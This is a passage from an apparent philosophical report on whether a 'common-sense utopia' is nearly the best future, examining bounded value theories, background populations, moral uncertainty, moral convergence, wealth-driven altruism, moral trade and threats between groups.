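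They also fit badly with the scale that defines the scores. Suppose that adding a happy population makes the world neither better nor worse. Then a world with that population at a wellbeing of 5 is exactly as good as a world without it, and so is a world with the same people at a wellbeing of 9. The two worlds with the added population are therefore equally good, which is absurd, because those people are better off in the second. The usual response is that neither world is comparable with the one without them, which means giving up completeness.

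Incomparability does not by itself support the easygoing view. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, describe a way to represent it with a set of value functions, where one world is better than another only if it scores higher on every function. Suppose that extinction scores 0 and a best feasible future scores 1 on every function, while common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on one function and 0.8 on another. A gamble between a best feasible future and extinction is better than the utopia if its chance of success is above 80%, and worse if the chance is below 0.01%. In between, neither is better. Someone with this view can refuse a 10% gamble without making a mistake, but they can't say that the guaranteed utopia is better, so they can't call it nearly the best.

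In another reply in the discussion thread, a reader who leans towards total hedonistic utilitarianism accepts that the target is narrow but questions whether people should aim at it. The reader compares society to a ship and would rather improve the ship than steer for a small island that it will probably miss. This advice about what to do doesn't change common-sense utopia's very low score.

### A ceiling on the value of the universe

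A low ceiling is therefore the most direct way to defend an easygoing view, but the defence depends heavily on what the ceiling applies to. The most natural candidate is the universe as a whole. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such a theory would be almost linear in practice. The universe is far larger than the part we can observe, and may be infinite, so it probably contains a vast number of other civilisations. If so, the universe is already far along the curve, and humanity can move it only a short distance, over which any smooth curve is close to a straight line.

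A small amount of good elsewhere in the universe greatly lowers the score of common-sense utopia. Let *b* be the amount of good elsewhere, again measured in common-sense utopias. Humanity's contribution is worth *v*(*b* + *q*) − *v*(*b*). The score is the value of adding one utopia divided by the value of adding 10²² of them, which is roughly 1 / (*b* + 1 + *k*) as long as *b* is much smaller than 10²². With *k* = 1/4, common-sense utopia scores 0.8 in an otherwise empty universe, 0.44 if there is one equally good civilisation elsewhere, 0.1 if there are nine, and 0.001 if there are a thousand. If the good elsewhere is far greater than anything humanity could create, the score falls to 10⁻²², the same as on a linear theory.

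Tarsney and Thomas prove related results for several theories on which the value of a world is not a simple sum over its inhabitants. On one variable-value view, for example, a world's value is its average wellbeing multiplied by a function of population size that levels off. They compare options given a "background population" of people and animals who exist whatever we do. If the background is large enough, this view ranks the options as a critical-level view would, with the critical level set at the background's average wellbeing. The value that extra people add or subtract then grows in proportion to their number.

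Average utilitarianism, on which a world is as good as the average wellbeing of its inhabitants, is the easiest case to work through. Adding *n* people at wellbeing *w* to a background of *Z* individuals with an average of *c* raises the average by

*n*(*w* − *c*) / (*Z* + *n*).

When *Z* is much larger than *n*, this is almost exactly *n*(*w* − *c*) / *Z*, so doubling the number of people nearly doubles the gain, even though the theory seems to ignore population size.

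In a 2020 version of the paper, Tarsney and Thomas estimate the size of the background population. If 10¹¹ mammals have been alive at any given time since the dinosaurs died out, and a tenth of them are replaced each year, about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived. A similar calculation for vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. Weighting mammals in proportion to their lifespan and number of cortical neurons, using the values for mice for all of them, reduces the first figure to about 2.3 × 10¹³, still thousands of times the present human population.

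This report's own calculation uses these figures to score common-sense utopia on average utilitarianism. Suppose the utopia lasts a billion years and people live for a century, so it contains 10¹⁸ lives. Bostrom's estimate for a civilisation that settles the stars is at least 10³² century-long lives. If people are equally happy in both futures, the background's average wellbeing is zero, and the present generation is small enough to ignore, the scores are as follows.

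| Background population | Size | Score of common-sense utopia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Past mammals, weighted by neurons and lifespan | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 0.99998 |
| Past mammals, counted equally | 6.6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.60 |
| Past vertebrates, counted equally | 5 × 10²⁰ | 0.002 |
| A thousand alien civilisations of 10³² lives each | 10³⁵ | 0.00000000000001 |

Earth's past is enough to bring the utopia's score below 0.5 if the average past vertebrate counts for more than about a five-hundredth of a person. Tarsney and Thomas think giving animals a lower weight conflicts with equal consideration, and doubt that any plausible principle would lower the weight of animals without also lowering the weight of some humans. But weighting by neurons and lifespan gives a mouse far less than a five-hundredth, and for anyone who accepts weights that low, the argument depends on the existence of aliens.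 Nobody knows whether aliens exist, although it would be very surprising if an infinite universe had none.

If the background consisted mainly of small wild animals, its average wellbeing would be close to zero and probably slightly negative. If it consisted mainly of advanced civilisations, Tarsney and Thomas say that "all bets are off", and those aliens could be very happy. If the average alien were better off than the citizens of common-sense utopia, creating the utopia would lower the average and so score below extinction, which is a very odd reason to think badly of a happy world.

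A defender might reply that only the part of the universe we can affect should count. Tarsney and Thomas discuss this reply for average utilitarianism and show that it can lead people with identical values to work against each other. Suppose Ann and Ben each care about average wellbeing from their own time onwards. Ann chooses between creating one person with a wellbeing of 0 now and one with a wellbeing of −1 later. Ben then chooses between creating three people at 5 and one person at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, Ben ignores that life as past and creates the one person at 6, for an average of 3 from Ann's point of view. If Ann creates the person at −1, Ben has to include that life and creates the three people at 5, for an average of 3.5. So Ann creates the person at −1 to influence Ben, although both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

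They also reply that a large background population remains even if we ignore the past, since our choices will hardly change how many wild animals live over the next century. They estimate this population at perhaps 10¹⁶ vertebrates. This reply works for everyday choices but not for choices about humanity's whole future, because 10¹⁶ is much smaller than the 10¹⁸ lives in common-sense utopia.

Some theories never become linear, however large the background. On geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism, each person's wellbeing counts for a fixed fraction less than that of the next worse-off person, so total value has a ceiling if wellbeing does. But the theory implies what Tarsney and Thomas call the Snobbish Conclusion. Adding one person whose life is excellent, but slightly worse than the best lives elsewhere, can make the world so much worse that no number of even better lives could make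 up for it. They write that this "seems crazy to us", and it makes the theory an unpromising basis for an easygoing view.

### A ceiling on what humanity adds

The ceiling could instead apply to the difference humanity makes. Common-sense utopia then scores 0.8 whether the universe holds no other civilisations or a trillion, because only humanity's contribution goes into the formula. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity's domain to a bubble rising from the ocean floor. On a difference-making theory, the value of what happens inside the bubble doesn't depend on how many other bubbles there are.

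Their main objection is that such theories violate stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as high a chance of a universe at least that good, and for some level a higher chance. It is hard to see how anyone who wanted the universe to go well could prefer the dominated option.

Here is an invented example. A fair coin has settled whether the rest of the universe contains one common-sense utopia or nothing, and nobody knows which. Humanity can choose between two plans:

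| | Rest of the universe is empty | Rest of the universe contains one utopia |
|---|---|---|
| Steady plan | Humanity adds 1, total 1 | Humanity adds 1, total 2 |
| Uneven plan | Humanity adds 2.1, total 2.1 | Humanity adds 0, total 1 |

The universe has an equal chance of containing 1 or 2 utopias' worth of good under the steady plan, and 1 or 2.1 under the uneven plan, so the uneven plan dominates. But with a ceiling on the difference humanity makes, the steady plan scores 0.8 for certain, while the uneven plan scores about 0.89 or 0, for an average of 0.45. The steady plan scores higher because it spreads humanity's own successes more evenly.

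The same thing can happen on a much larger scale. Imagine a million civilisations that each choose between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a 1% chance of a future 10²² times as large, with extinction otherwise. If they all take the guarantee, the universe contains a million utopias. If they all gamble independently, about 10,000 succeed, and the universe almost certainly contains around 10²⁶ utopias' worth of good. An easygoing person could reply, and many people would agree, that a million surviving civilisations are better than 10,000 enormous ones. That reply concerns the value of the whole universe, so it doesn't support applying the ceiling only to what each civilisation adds.

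*Better difference-making views*, an essay on the EA Forum, suggests some repairs. One of them, called statewise sorting, compares outcomes by rank, worst with worst and best with best, instead of state by state. In the example, extinction would leave the universe with a total of 0 or 1. The steady plan gives 1 or 2, so it adds 1 in each case. The uneven plan gives 1 or 2.1, so it adds 1 or 1.1 and is judged better, as it should be. The drawback is that humanity's contribution in a given future now depends on how that future ranks among the possible outcomes, so the future no longer has a fixed score of its own.

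A defender could also accept the violation. People often care about their own family or country in a way that doesn't reduce to caring about the total good in the universe, and they might care about humanity in the same way. This position is coherent, because "value" in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition of existential catastrophe means whatever we care about. But it is partial to humanity, and its defender has to give up the claim that common-sense utopia is nearly the best future from an impartial point of view.

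### Adding up goods and bads

Real futures will probably contain some suffering and injustice along with everything good, so a bounded theory also needs a way to combine them. With *g* for the amount of good and *b* now standing for the amount of bad in humanity's future, the two simplest formulas are:

- separate aggregation: *v*(*g*) + *v*(−*b*)
- joint aggregation: *v*(*g* − *b*)

Separate aggregation applies the curve to goods and bads before combining them, whereas joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and applies the curve to the net amount. Suppose one unit of bad exactly cancels one unit of good on a linear theory, and the curve is symmetrical, so that *v*(−*b*) = −*v*(*b*). In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, humanity can produce either 10 units of good and 1 of bad, or 5 units of good and no bad. With *k* = 1/4, the mixed future scores 0.18 on separate aggregation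 and 0.97 on joint aggregation. The future with no bad scores 0.95 on both.

The gap becomes extreme in large futures:

| Future | Linear | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common-sense utopia with no bads | 10⁻²² | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| An ideal civilisation around all 10²² stars | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, but one star system is bad | Almost 1 | 0.2 | Almost 1 |
| 51% of star systems are good and 49% are bad | 0.02 | Almost 0 | Almost 1 |
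| Equal amounts of good and bad across the universe, plus one common-sense utopia | 10⁻²² | Almost 0 | 0.8 |

In the third row, one part in 10²² is enough to spoil the future on separate aggregation. The same fraction of the world's present wealth, about $400 trillion, is roughly four millionths of a cent. Because the value of the goods is already at its ceiling, more goods elsewhere in the universe cannot make up for one star system of misery. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that separate aggregation is fussy as well, since hardly any civilisation that spread across the universe would avoid every such flaw.

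This argument is good for large futures but doesn't apply to small ones. Under separate aggregation, if common-sense utopia stays around one star and 1% of its resources go to something bad, it still scores 0.76, and even at nearly 10% it is mostly-great. If practically no civilisation could settle the universe without creating a star system's worth of misery somewhere, the best feasible future might be small and careful, and common-sense utopia would be close to the best. Anyone who accepts this has to regard settling the universe as a terrible risk, even if nearly all of the settled worlds would be wonderful. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a surviving humanity to settle other star systems, so under separate aggregation most default futures would still do badly.

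Joint aggregation avoids the problem and is the only kind of bounded theory that Moorhouse and MacAskill accept is probably easygoing. They object that it lets a tiny change make a large difference to a future's value, as in the last row of the table. In that example, the universe contains vast and exactly balanced amounts of joy and misery, so it is worth no more than extinction. Adding one happy star system raises its value most of the way to that of the best feasible future.

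That is strange, but a defender might accept it, because perfect balances are extremely rare and on a linear theory the balanced universe is also worth no more than extinction. The fourth row seems a more serious problem. Almost half of the universe is in misery, yet the future scores almost 1, so rescuing 4.9 × 10²¹ star systems from that misery would improve it by almost nothing. It is hard to believe that a future with so much room for improvement is nearly the best.

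### How bad the worst futures are

A theory that limits how good the future can be must also specify whether there is a limit to how bad it can be. The symmetrical curve has a floor at −1. One star system of misery, with nothing good anywhere, scores −0.8, and a universe of misery scores −1. Suppose humanity has already created one star system of misery and nothing good. On separate aggregation, it would then be worth creating one common-sense utopia even if doing so filled the rest of the universe with misery, because the total would be 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which is better than −0.8. On joint aggregation, it would be worth accepting a coin toss between filling the universe with misery and cancelling out the existing misery, because the average of −1 and 0 is −0.5, which is also better than −0.8. Moorhouse and MacAskill think these implications make any meaningful floor implausible, and very few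 people would disagree after seeing the numbers.

Lowering the floor on value makes extinction look better. Suppose the alternative to extinction is common-sense utopia, at 0.8, with some chance of the worst feasible future instead. With a floor of −1, extinction is better only if that chance is above 44%. If the worst feasible future scores −100, a chance of 0.8% is enough, and if it scores −10,000, 0.008% is enough. If there is no floor, and each star system of misery takes away as much as a common-sense utopia adds, a chance of about one in 10²² is enough, and nobody could credibly claim that the risk is lower than that.

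Moorhouse and MacAskill call it "a strange conclusion" that the most plausible easygoing theory is also unusually likely to favour extinction. The easygoing view appealed because it implied that people shouldn't give up a wonderful future for a gamble that could end in extinction. Yet the theory meant to capture this idea could rank extinction above the wonderful future because of a tiny risk.

Defenders have three replies, but none removes the difficulty. First, Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that if humanity died out, aliens might settle our part of the universe and be even more likely to create something terrible, but this depends on a guess about aliens. Second, a theory that ranks extinction higher doesn't imply that anyone may bring it about, just as a linear theory can rank a reckless gamble higher without permitting it. This leaves the ranking as it was. Third, a defender could choose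 a moderate floor, such as −100, and accept a weaker version of both problems. Extinction would still be better than a 99% chance of common-sense utopia and a 1% chance of the worst future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think all this makes easygoingness unlikely, because only a narrow slice of the possible theories is easygoing and those theories have serious problems. The first reason is weak. A theory's share of a classification is little evidence of how likely it is to be true, and the intuition about common-sense utopia supports the theories in that slice. The second reason is much stronger. To hold the view, a person has to believe that value levels off very early, that only humanity's own contribution counts, and that vast misery either cancels out or makes settling the universe a terrible risk. They also have to choose between a shallow floor and a theory that could favour extinction.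 Someone confident enough in the utopia could accept all of this, but their theory would be far less commonsensical than the intuition it started from.

### Uncertainty between theories

Most people who work through these arguments will be unsure which theory is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill show why it is harder than it sounds to resolve this uncertainty by averaging the theories, weighting each by how likely one thinks it is. In their example, a person gives equal credence to three utilitarian theories that differ over whether value has a ceiling and a floor.

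| Future | Unbounded | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average score of common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.53, so it is just mostly-great. The person then has to choose between two options:

| Option | Near-best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
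|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Scoring the near-best future as 1 and the dystopia as the worst feasible future gives these expected values:

| Theory | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.05 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |
| Ceiling and floor | 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |
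| Ceiling only | 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77 | 0.7 − 0.1 × 10,000 = −999.3 |
| Average | 0.53 | −332.7 |

The safety-focused option comes out far ahead, and the upside-focused option comes out far worse than extinction. Both results are due almost entirely to the −10,000 in one theory.

But setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every theory was an arbitrary choice. Averaging the numbers assumes that the difference between these two outcomes matters equally on all three theories, and nothing in the theories requires this.

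Moorhouse and MacAskill also object to fixing the scale by the best feasible future. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On an unbounded theory, this makes the best feasible future over a billion times better. If that future must still score 1, the value of everything familiar shrinks by the same factor, so the unbounded theory loses nearly all its influence over ordinary choices. It would be absurd to disregard a theory because the universe turned out to be larger than we thought.

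Variance normalisation gives the theories more equal influence by rescaling each one so that its values have the same spread over a fixed probability distribution of outcomes. The theory without a floor is scaled down the most, because its value of −10,000 gives it an enormous spread. On the distribution that Moorhouse and MacAskill use, the safety-focused option comes out only slightly ahead of the other.

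The result depends on that distribution. If the four futures in the example are equally likely, a separate calculation puts the upside-focused option ahead by 0.78 standard deviations on the unbounded theory and behind by 0.22 and 0.23 on the other two, so it wins overall. If the chances are instead 10% for the best feasible future, 69.9% for common-sense utopia, 20% for extinction and 0.1% for the worst feasible future, the upside-focused option is ahead by 1.82 on the unbounded theory and behind by 0.50 and 3.16 on the others, so it loses overall. The worst future's badness gets more weight when that future is less likely in the distribution.

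The remaining method compares the theories in pairs. The unbounded theory and the theory with only a ceiling both count bads in direct proportion to their amount, so it seems natural to treat the worst feasible future as equally bad on both. Moorhouse and MacAskill support this by imagining the ceiling moving lower and lower. In the limit, only suffering counts, and ordinary utilitarians and people who care only about suffering plausibly agree about how bad suffering is. Similarly, the best feasible future seems equally good on the two theories with a ceiling.

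Making the worst feasible future equally bad on both theories in the first pair requires multiplying every number on the unbounded theory by 10,000. The safety-focused option then averages about 167 and the upside-focused option about 1,667, which reverses their ranking. The same calculation gives common-sense utopia a combined score of about 0.00026 instead of 0.53. Someone with the same credences in the three theories would therefore go from thinking that locking in the utopia could never destroy half of the future's expected value to thinking that it easily could.

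The reversal also holds if we compare the theories by common-sense utopia rather than by their worst futures. We could assume that this utopia is equally good on all three theories, because it is the future closest to anything we know. This multiplies the unbounded theory's numbers by 8,000, and the upside-focused option still wins, by about 1,267 to 134. If small and familiar amounts of good or bad matter equally on every theory, large amounts matter far more on the theory without a ceiling than on the others.

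Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the fairest ways to handle this uncertainty are themselves fussy, at least for choices between futures that are all better than extinction. They also mention a way to resist this conclusion. People who accept an unbounded theory but don't yet know what the universe is like might want to save their influence for the possible universes in which they could create the most value. Those universes would be far richer than ours, perhaps infinitely so, and the unbounded theory would then have very little influence in ours. An easygoing person might object more simply that a theory shouldn't gain influence just because it assigns bigger numbers to the same choice. But that objection also applies to the theory with a ceiling and no floor, whose −10,000 made the safety-focused option win so easily.

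## Whether society would aim at a near-best future

If mostly-great futures are a narrow target, humanity will probably have to aim for one to reach it. Success could still be likely, just as engineers who set out to build an aircraft are likely to produce one that flies. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill, adds an example with no designer. Only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for working wings, yet flight evolved more than once because natural selection favoured it.

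Moorhouse and MacAskill picture humanity as the crew of a ship and a mostly-great future as a small, distant island. The whole crew might want to reach the island and know the way, as a society might if it agreed about what is best. A few sailors might set off in smaller boats, as a minority might pursue the good and trade with everyone else. Or none of the sailors might care about the island, but their employer pays them only if they do their jobs, so self-interest gets them there.

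### Agreement about what is best

In the most hopeful scenario, most people with power come to understand what makes a future good and care enough to pursue it. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence, and they assume it would produce a mostly-great future as long as nothing stopped people from acting on their views.

To aim at a near-best future, people must want to promote the good, whatever it turns out to be. Suppose two people give money to fight poverty, but only one would switch to another cause on learning that it did more good. Philosophers say that this person wants to promote the good *de dicto*. Someone attached to a fixed cause will hit a narrow target only if that cause happens to be the right one.

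If convergence were strong enough, even a world dictator would work out what is best and bring it about. Moorhouse and MacAskill were surprised by how many readers of their drafts believed convergence is that strong. They disagree, and begin by rejecting two reasons for optimism based on the world today.

People already agree about a great deal, including the value of health, wealth and autonomy. But they can agree about such useful goods and still have very different ultimate aims, as supporters of rival theories of wellbeing do. Some of the agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop, and in 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

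People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and more of it might make their views diverge. In the simplest model, everyone's views start at the same point and change in random steps, so the typical distance between two people's views grows with the square root of the amount of reflection. After 10,000 times as much reflection, their views are 100 times as far apart. The model illustrates the worry but can't support it, because it assumes that reflection doesn't tend to move anyone's views toward the truth, which is the point in dispute.

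The other reason for optimism is moral progress. Over the last few centuries, prevailing views have improved on slavery, democracy and the treatment of women. But people judge the past by their own values, so they would see history as progress whatever values it had produced. Liberal values might have spread because of who won certain wars, or because they suit industrial economies, and neither cause is guaranteed to continue. Values may not even be converging. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite, but have not vetted, a study by Jackson and Medvedev (2024) in which Western countries and the rest of the world moved further apart over 40 years on matters such as divorce and homosexuality.

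Their best reply is that progress happened because slaves, workers and women protested, organised and persuaded. But several of the mistakes that could remove most of a future's value have no victims who could campaign against them. Humans kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't protest. People who never exist can't object, and a digital mind might enjoy its servitude because its makers designed it to.

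Superintelligent advisers could help by correcting factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which cause much present disagreement. They might also find moral arguments that no human would think of. But people would choose what to ask them, and politicians today mostly pick advisers who share their outlook and can help them carry it out. People also may not want to act on what they would conclude after reflection. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner may suspect that they would spend the money on strangers if they reflected for a million years, and still buy the present.

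### Why moral truth might not be enough

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument against convergence covers both moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and antirealism, which denies this. They argue that convergence is unlikely on either view, though more likely if realism is true.

If moral realism is true, different people could discover the same moral truth, but that truth might be very strange and demand things that few people want to do. Philosophers disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate people by themselves. If they do, people may avoid learning anything that would make them give up what they want, as some avoid lectures about donating to charity. If they don't, people may accept the truth without acting on it, like those who think they should donate more but never do.

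If moral antirealism is true, there is no independent moral truth to find. Moorhouse and MacAskill focus on subjectivism, the view that the best outcome is roughly the one you prefer, or would prefer after reflecting in the way you think best. Morality then requires little that you wouldn't want on reflection, but other people have less reason to reach the same views as you.

Two people who both become classical utilitarians still have to agree about what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including some that nobody has ever had. Without facts to guide them, agreeing would be like "picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack". They also have to decide how to reflect, for instance how far to trust their intuitions when those intuitions conflict with a simpler theory.

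This half of the argument is only as strong as the case for a narrow target. If the two utilitarians each thought most kinds of bliss were at least half as good as the best kind, they could disagree about the details and still consider each other's ideal futures mostly-great. Moorhouse and MacAskill rely on their earlier claim that the value of different uses of resources has a fat tail, and the evidence for it is thin. The realist half depends on a guess about psychology. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that, on strong forms of realism, reflection could itself create the desire to do what is best.

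The argument makes it harder to hold the popular position that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. If the target is very narrow, the tastes that humans share are too vague to lead them all to it. Something about the world, such as much better arguments for one view, would have to lead different minds to that view, and it would probably lead some non-human minds there too. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think that either broad convergence or almost none is more likely.

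### Pooling evidence

A separate argument for convergence applies to people who want to do whatever is right. Each should be unsure which moral theory is true and treat the others' opinions as evidence. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people who start with the same probabilities cannot disagree about a claim once their current probabilities for it are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's, knows that the other knows this, and so on. This holds even if they have seen different evidence. People who shared everything they knew about ethics might therefore come to agree on how likely each moral theory is to be true, and so want similar futures.

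The assumption that people share a starting point is the weak point. Moral disagreement is often about how plausible a theory was initially, or whether an intuition is evidence at all, and the theorem doesn't show how people with different starting points should settle that. If subjectivism is true, each person is asking what they themselves would prefer, so they may have no common question to pool evidence about.

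Two people with identical credences could still want very different futures if they compare the theories' scales differently. Someone who divides their credence between bounded and unbounded theories can rank a safe option far above or far below a risky one, depending on how they make that comparison. Even if people agreed on a theory, it could be the wrong one.

The argument also doesn't apply to people committed to a fixed cause. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, and each would want this whatever the truth about ethics, no exchange of evidence will make them agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would find the idea of deferring to their idealised selves confusing or unpleasant. Pooling evidence could help a society of moral inquirers a lot, but that gives little reason to expect such a society to exist.

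### Whether good enough civilisations drift towards the best

Perhaps people don't need to agree now, because a decent society will keep improving until it gets close to the best. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) published an email in which Bostrom mentions the thought that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track". Bostrom doesn't develop the idea there, but one possible argument for it is that a society with free debate and a habit of correcting its mistakes has a very long time to correct them.

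MacAskill and Assadi interpret the claim to mean that any civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of possible value would go on to achieve 90%. They compare this to a planet's gravity, which pulls objects that come close enough into orbit or down to the surface, while those far enough away escape. If the claim is right, near-best futures similarly have a wide basin of attraction.

Their main counterexample is an immortal dictator with complete power. What happens to society would depend mostly on what the dictator wants. The dictator might learn what is good and not care. If learning what is good would make anyone pursue it, the dictator could refuse to hear the arguments, or commit the world's resources to some other purpose beforehand. Competition couldn't force an improvement either, because there would be no rival societies.

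This refutes the claim that every surviving civilisation ends up near the best. But Bostrom wrote only of "many" civilisations that are "sufficiently good", and a dictatorship may not be good enough to start with. The more important reply is that people in a free society can also find out what is best and still prefer their own interests or ideology, and decisions made long before may limit what they can do.

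The basin of attraction around the best future also has to include societies that are far below it. People want wealth, health and freedom for their own sakes, which explains why a society would keep improving until it had plenty of them. On a fussy view, that might bring it to only 1% of the value of the best future. Going from 1% to 90% requires a motive to look for improvements whose absence nobody notices. Beckstead agrees with Bostrom that it matters a great deal whether advanced civilisations could settle into many different long-term states or naturally settle near the best one. Beckstead argues that unless we can be highly confident that they settle near the best, the enormous size of the future doesn't by itself show that reducing existential risk is more important than making other lasting improvements.

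### Running out of selfish uses for wealth

Another hopeful argument requires only weak moral motives. A person's second house matters less to them than their first, and their hundredth hardly matters at all. The benefit of extra spending on others declines much more slowly. So if people become millions of times richer, even those who care only slightly about doing good might spend nearly everything on it.

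Moorhouse and MacAskill represent such a person with the formula *U* = *f*(*x*) + *y*. Here *x* is what the person spends on themselves, *y* is what they spend on doing good, and *f* is a curve that flattens out. For an invented example, let

*U* = ln(*x*) + *y* / 1,000,000,000,

with both amounts in dollars. An extra dollar of selfish spending adds 1/*x*, and an extra dollar of moral spending always adds one billionth. This person spends their first billion dollars entirely on themselves, so almost everyone with these preferences would now give nothing away. But with a trillion dollars, they would devote 99.9% of it to doing good.

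But some selfish desires may not level off. A person might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want ever more galaxies as collector's items. If a third term in the formula adds two billionths for each dollar spent on galaxies, the person spends half a billion dollars on ordinary comforts, spends all the rest on galaxies, and never gives anything away, however rich they become. As people grow very rich, they therefore put more of their wealth towards whichever desire levels off most slowly, and if two desires never level off, all further spending goes to the stronger one.

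Rivalry can have the same effect even if each person's desire has a limit. MacAskill and Assadi point out that someone who wants to be the richest person alive will stop caring about more money once they are. But if many people want this, no amount of money will satisfy them all. Moral spending might also go to the wrong things, such as endless temples to a favoured god.

How today's billionaires use their money gives some evidence about whether society would aim at a near-best future, though it is weaker than it first appears. Billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, they earn $800 billion a year, of which they give away roughly $50 billion, or 6%. But they reinvest most of their income, and Moorhouse and MacAskill note that philanthropy may be 20–50% of what they spend. That share is more encouraging, although much of what they save could go to heirs or more investments.

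People may also fail to fund moral aims they care about, because each hopes others will pay. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) gives ending factory farming as an example of something many people want a little. Suppose a thousand people each value a dollar of their own spending at 1 and a dollar spent by anyone on this cause at 0.01. Acting alone, each spends the dollar on themselves. If they all agree to give a dollar to the cause, each loses 1 and gains 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. So coordination could greatly increase moral spending even if selfish desires never level off.

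*Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of a podcast interview, describes an unusual solution from Tom Davidson. In a large universe, one civilisation's choice to fund a shared cause is evidence that many similar civilisations are doing the same, which gives that civilisation a stronger reason to contribute. Many philosophers reject theories of choice in which such evidence is a reason to act. Even if people do cooperate, they will fund causes they already agree on, which may have little to do with the best uses of a galaxy.

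Generous people could also come to own more over time, because they save to help people later. If savers with 1% of the world's wealth grew it by 3% a year while everyone else managed 2%, they would own half after about 470 years. But misers and zealots can be just as patient, and if someone divides up the resources of space this century, patient savers won't have time to build up a larger share first.

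### Trade between moral views

If a mostly-great future is a narrow target, Moorhouse and MacAskill think humanity is most likely to reach it through compromise. Compromise needs only a minority who hold the correct view and act on it. They consider minorities as small as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today.

*Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one example, Rebecca and Christopher each plan to give $1,000 to charity, hers for gun rights and his for gun control. Their gifts would largely cancel out, so they agree to send both to Oxfam, which they both support. Both think the deal makes the world better, even though they still disagree about guns.

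The gains could be far larger when people divide up the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a society in which most people want a common-sense utopia and a few are total utilitarians. Suppose the majority have a claim to 99% of every galaxy and the utilitarians to 1%. The majority care only about how much of the Milky Way they control. The utilitarians care about how much of the whole universe goes to the best possible use, and see no value in what the majority would do with it.

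If the groups don't trade, the majority score the future at 0.99 and the utilitarians score it at 0.01. If they trade, the utilitarians give up their share of the Milky Way in exchange for every other galaxy. The majority's score rises to 1. The utilitarians' score rises to almost 1, because they give up 1% of one galaxy, or about one two-trillionth of the universe, and gain nearly all the rest.

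Real groups would find this harder to arrange. Ord distinguishes trusting someone to keep their side of a bargain from trusting that they wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. Contracts can help only with the first kind of trust. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent negotiators to make contracts far more reliable and to find many deals that people would miss.

The example also assumes that the majority doesn't want distant galaxies. If other groups want them too, as collector's items or as sites for temples, the utilitarians have to share. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people whose desires never level off as among people in general. So if one person in 1,000 is an altruist, altruists would be about one in 100 of those competing for the distant galaxies, and with equal claims would get roughly 1% of them. Even that share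 helps the correct view only if the altruists agree about what to do with it.

Two groups who want the same galaxies can both gain if they find a use that suits both. Suppose hedonists and people who prize wisdom each control half the galaxies and regard the other's plans as worthless. If each group pursues its own ideal, each scores the future at 0.5. They could instead fill all the galaxies with beings who are both blissful and wise. If this is 80% as good as the ideal on each view, both scores rise to 0.8. If it is only 40% as good, both groups do better by keeping their own halves. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that, on linear theories with very specific ideals, such compromises will typically be worse than dividing the galaxies.

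Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) argues that groups competing for power may each expect more from compromise than from a winner-takes-all struggle. But a group whose values are linear in resources regards a guaranteed 30% of the universe as just as good as a 30% chance of all of it, so it would gain from compromise mainly by avoiding the destruction a fight would cause.

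### Threats

Suppose the majority in the earlier example make a threat instead of an offer. They will fill 10% of the other galaxies with misery unless the utilitarians hand over their share of the Milky Way for nothing. Each galaxy of misery cancels out the value of one galaxy put to the best use.

| Outcome | Majority's score | Utilitarians' score |
|---|---|---|
| No contact between the groups | 0.99 | 0.01 |
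| Trade | 1 | Almost 1 |
| Threat, and the utilitarians give in | 1 | 0.01 |
| Threat, and the majority carry it out | 0.99 | −0.09 |

If the utilitarians believe the threat, they will give in and lose the whole gain from trade. The majority get the Milky Way either way, but if they have even a slight use for the other galaxies, they do better by threatening than by trading, because they keep those galaxies too.

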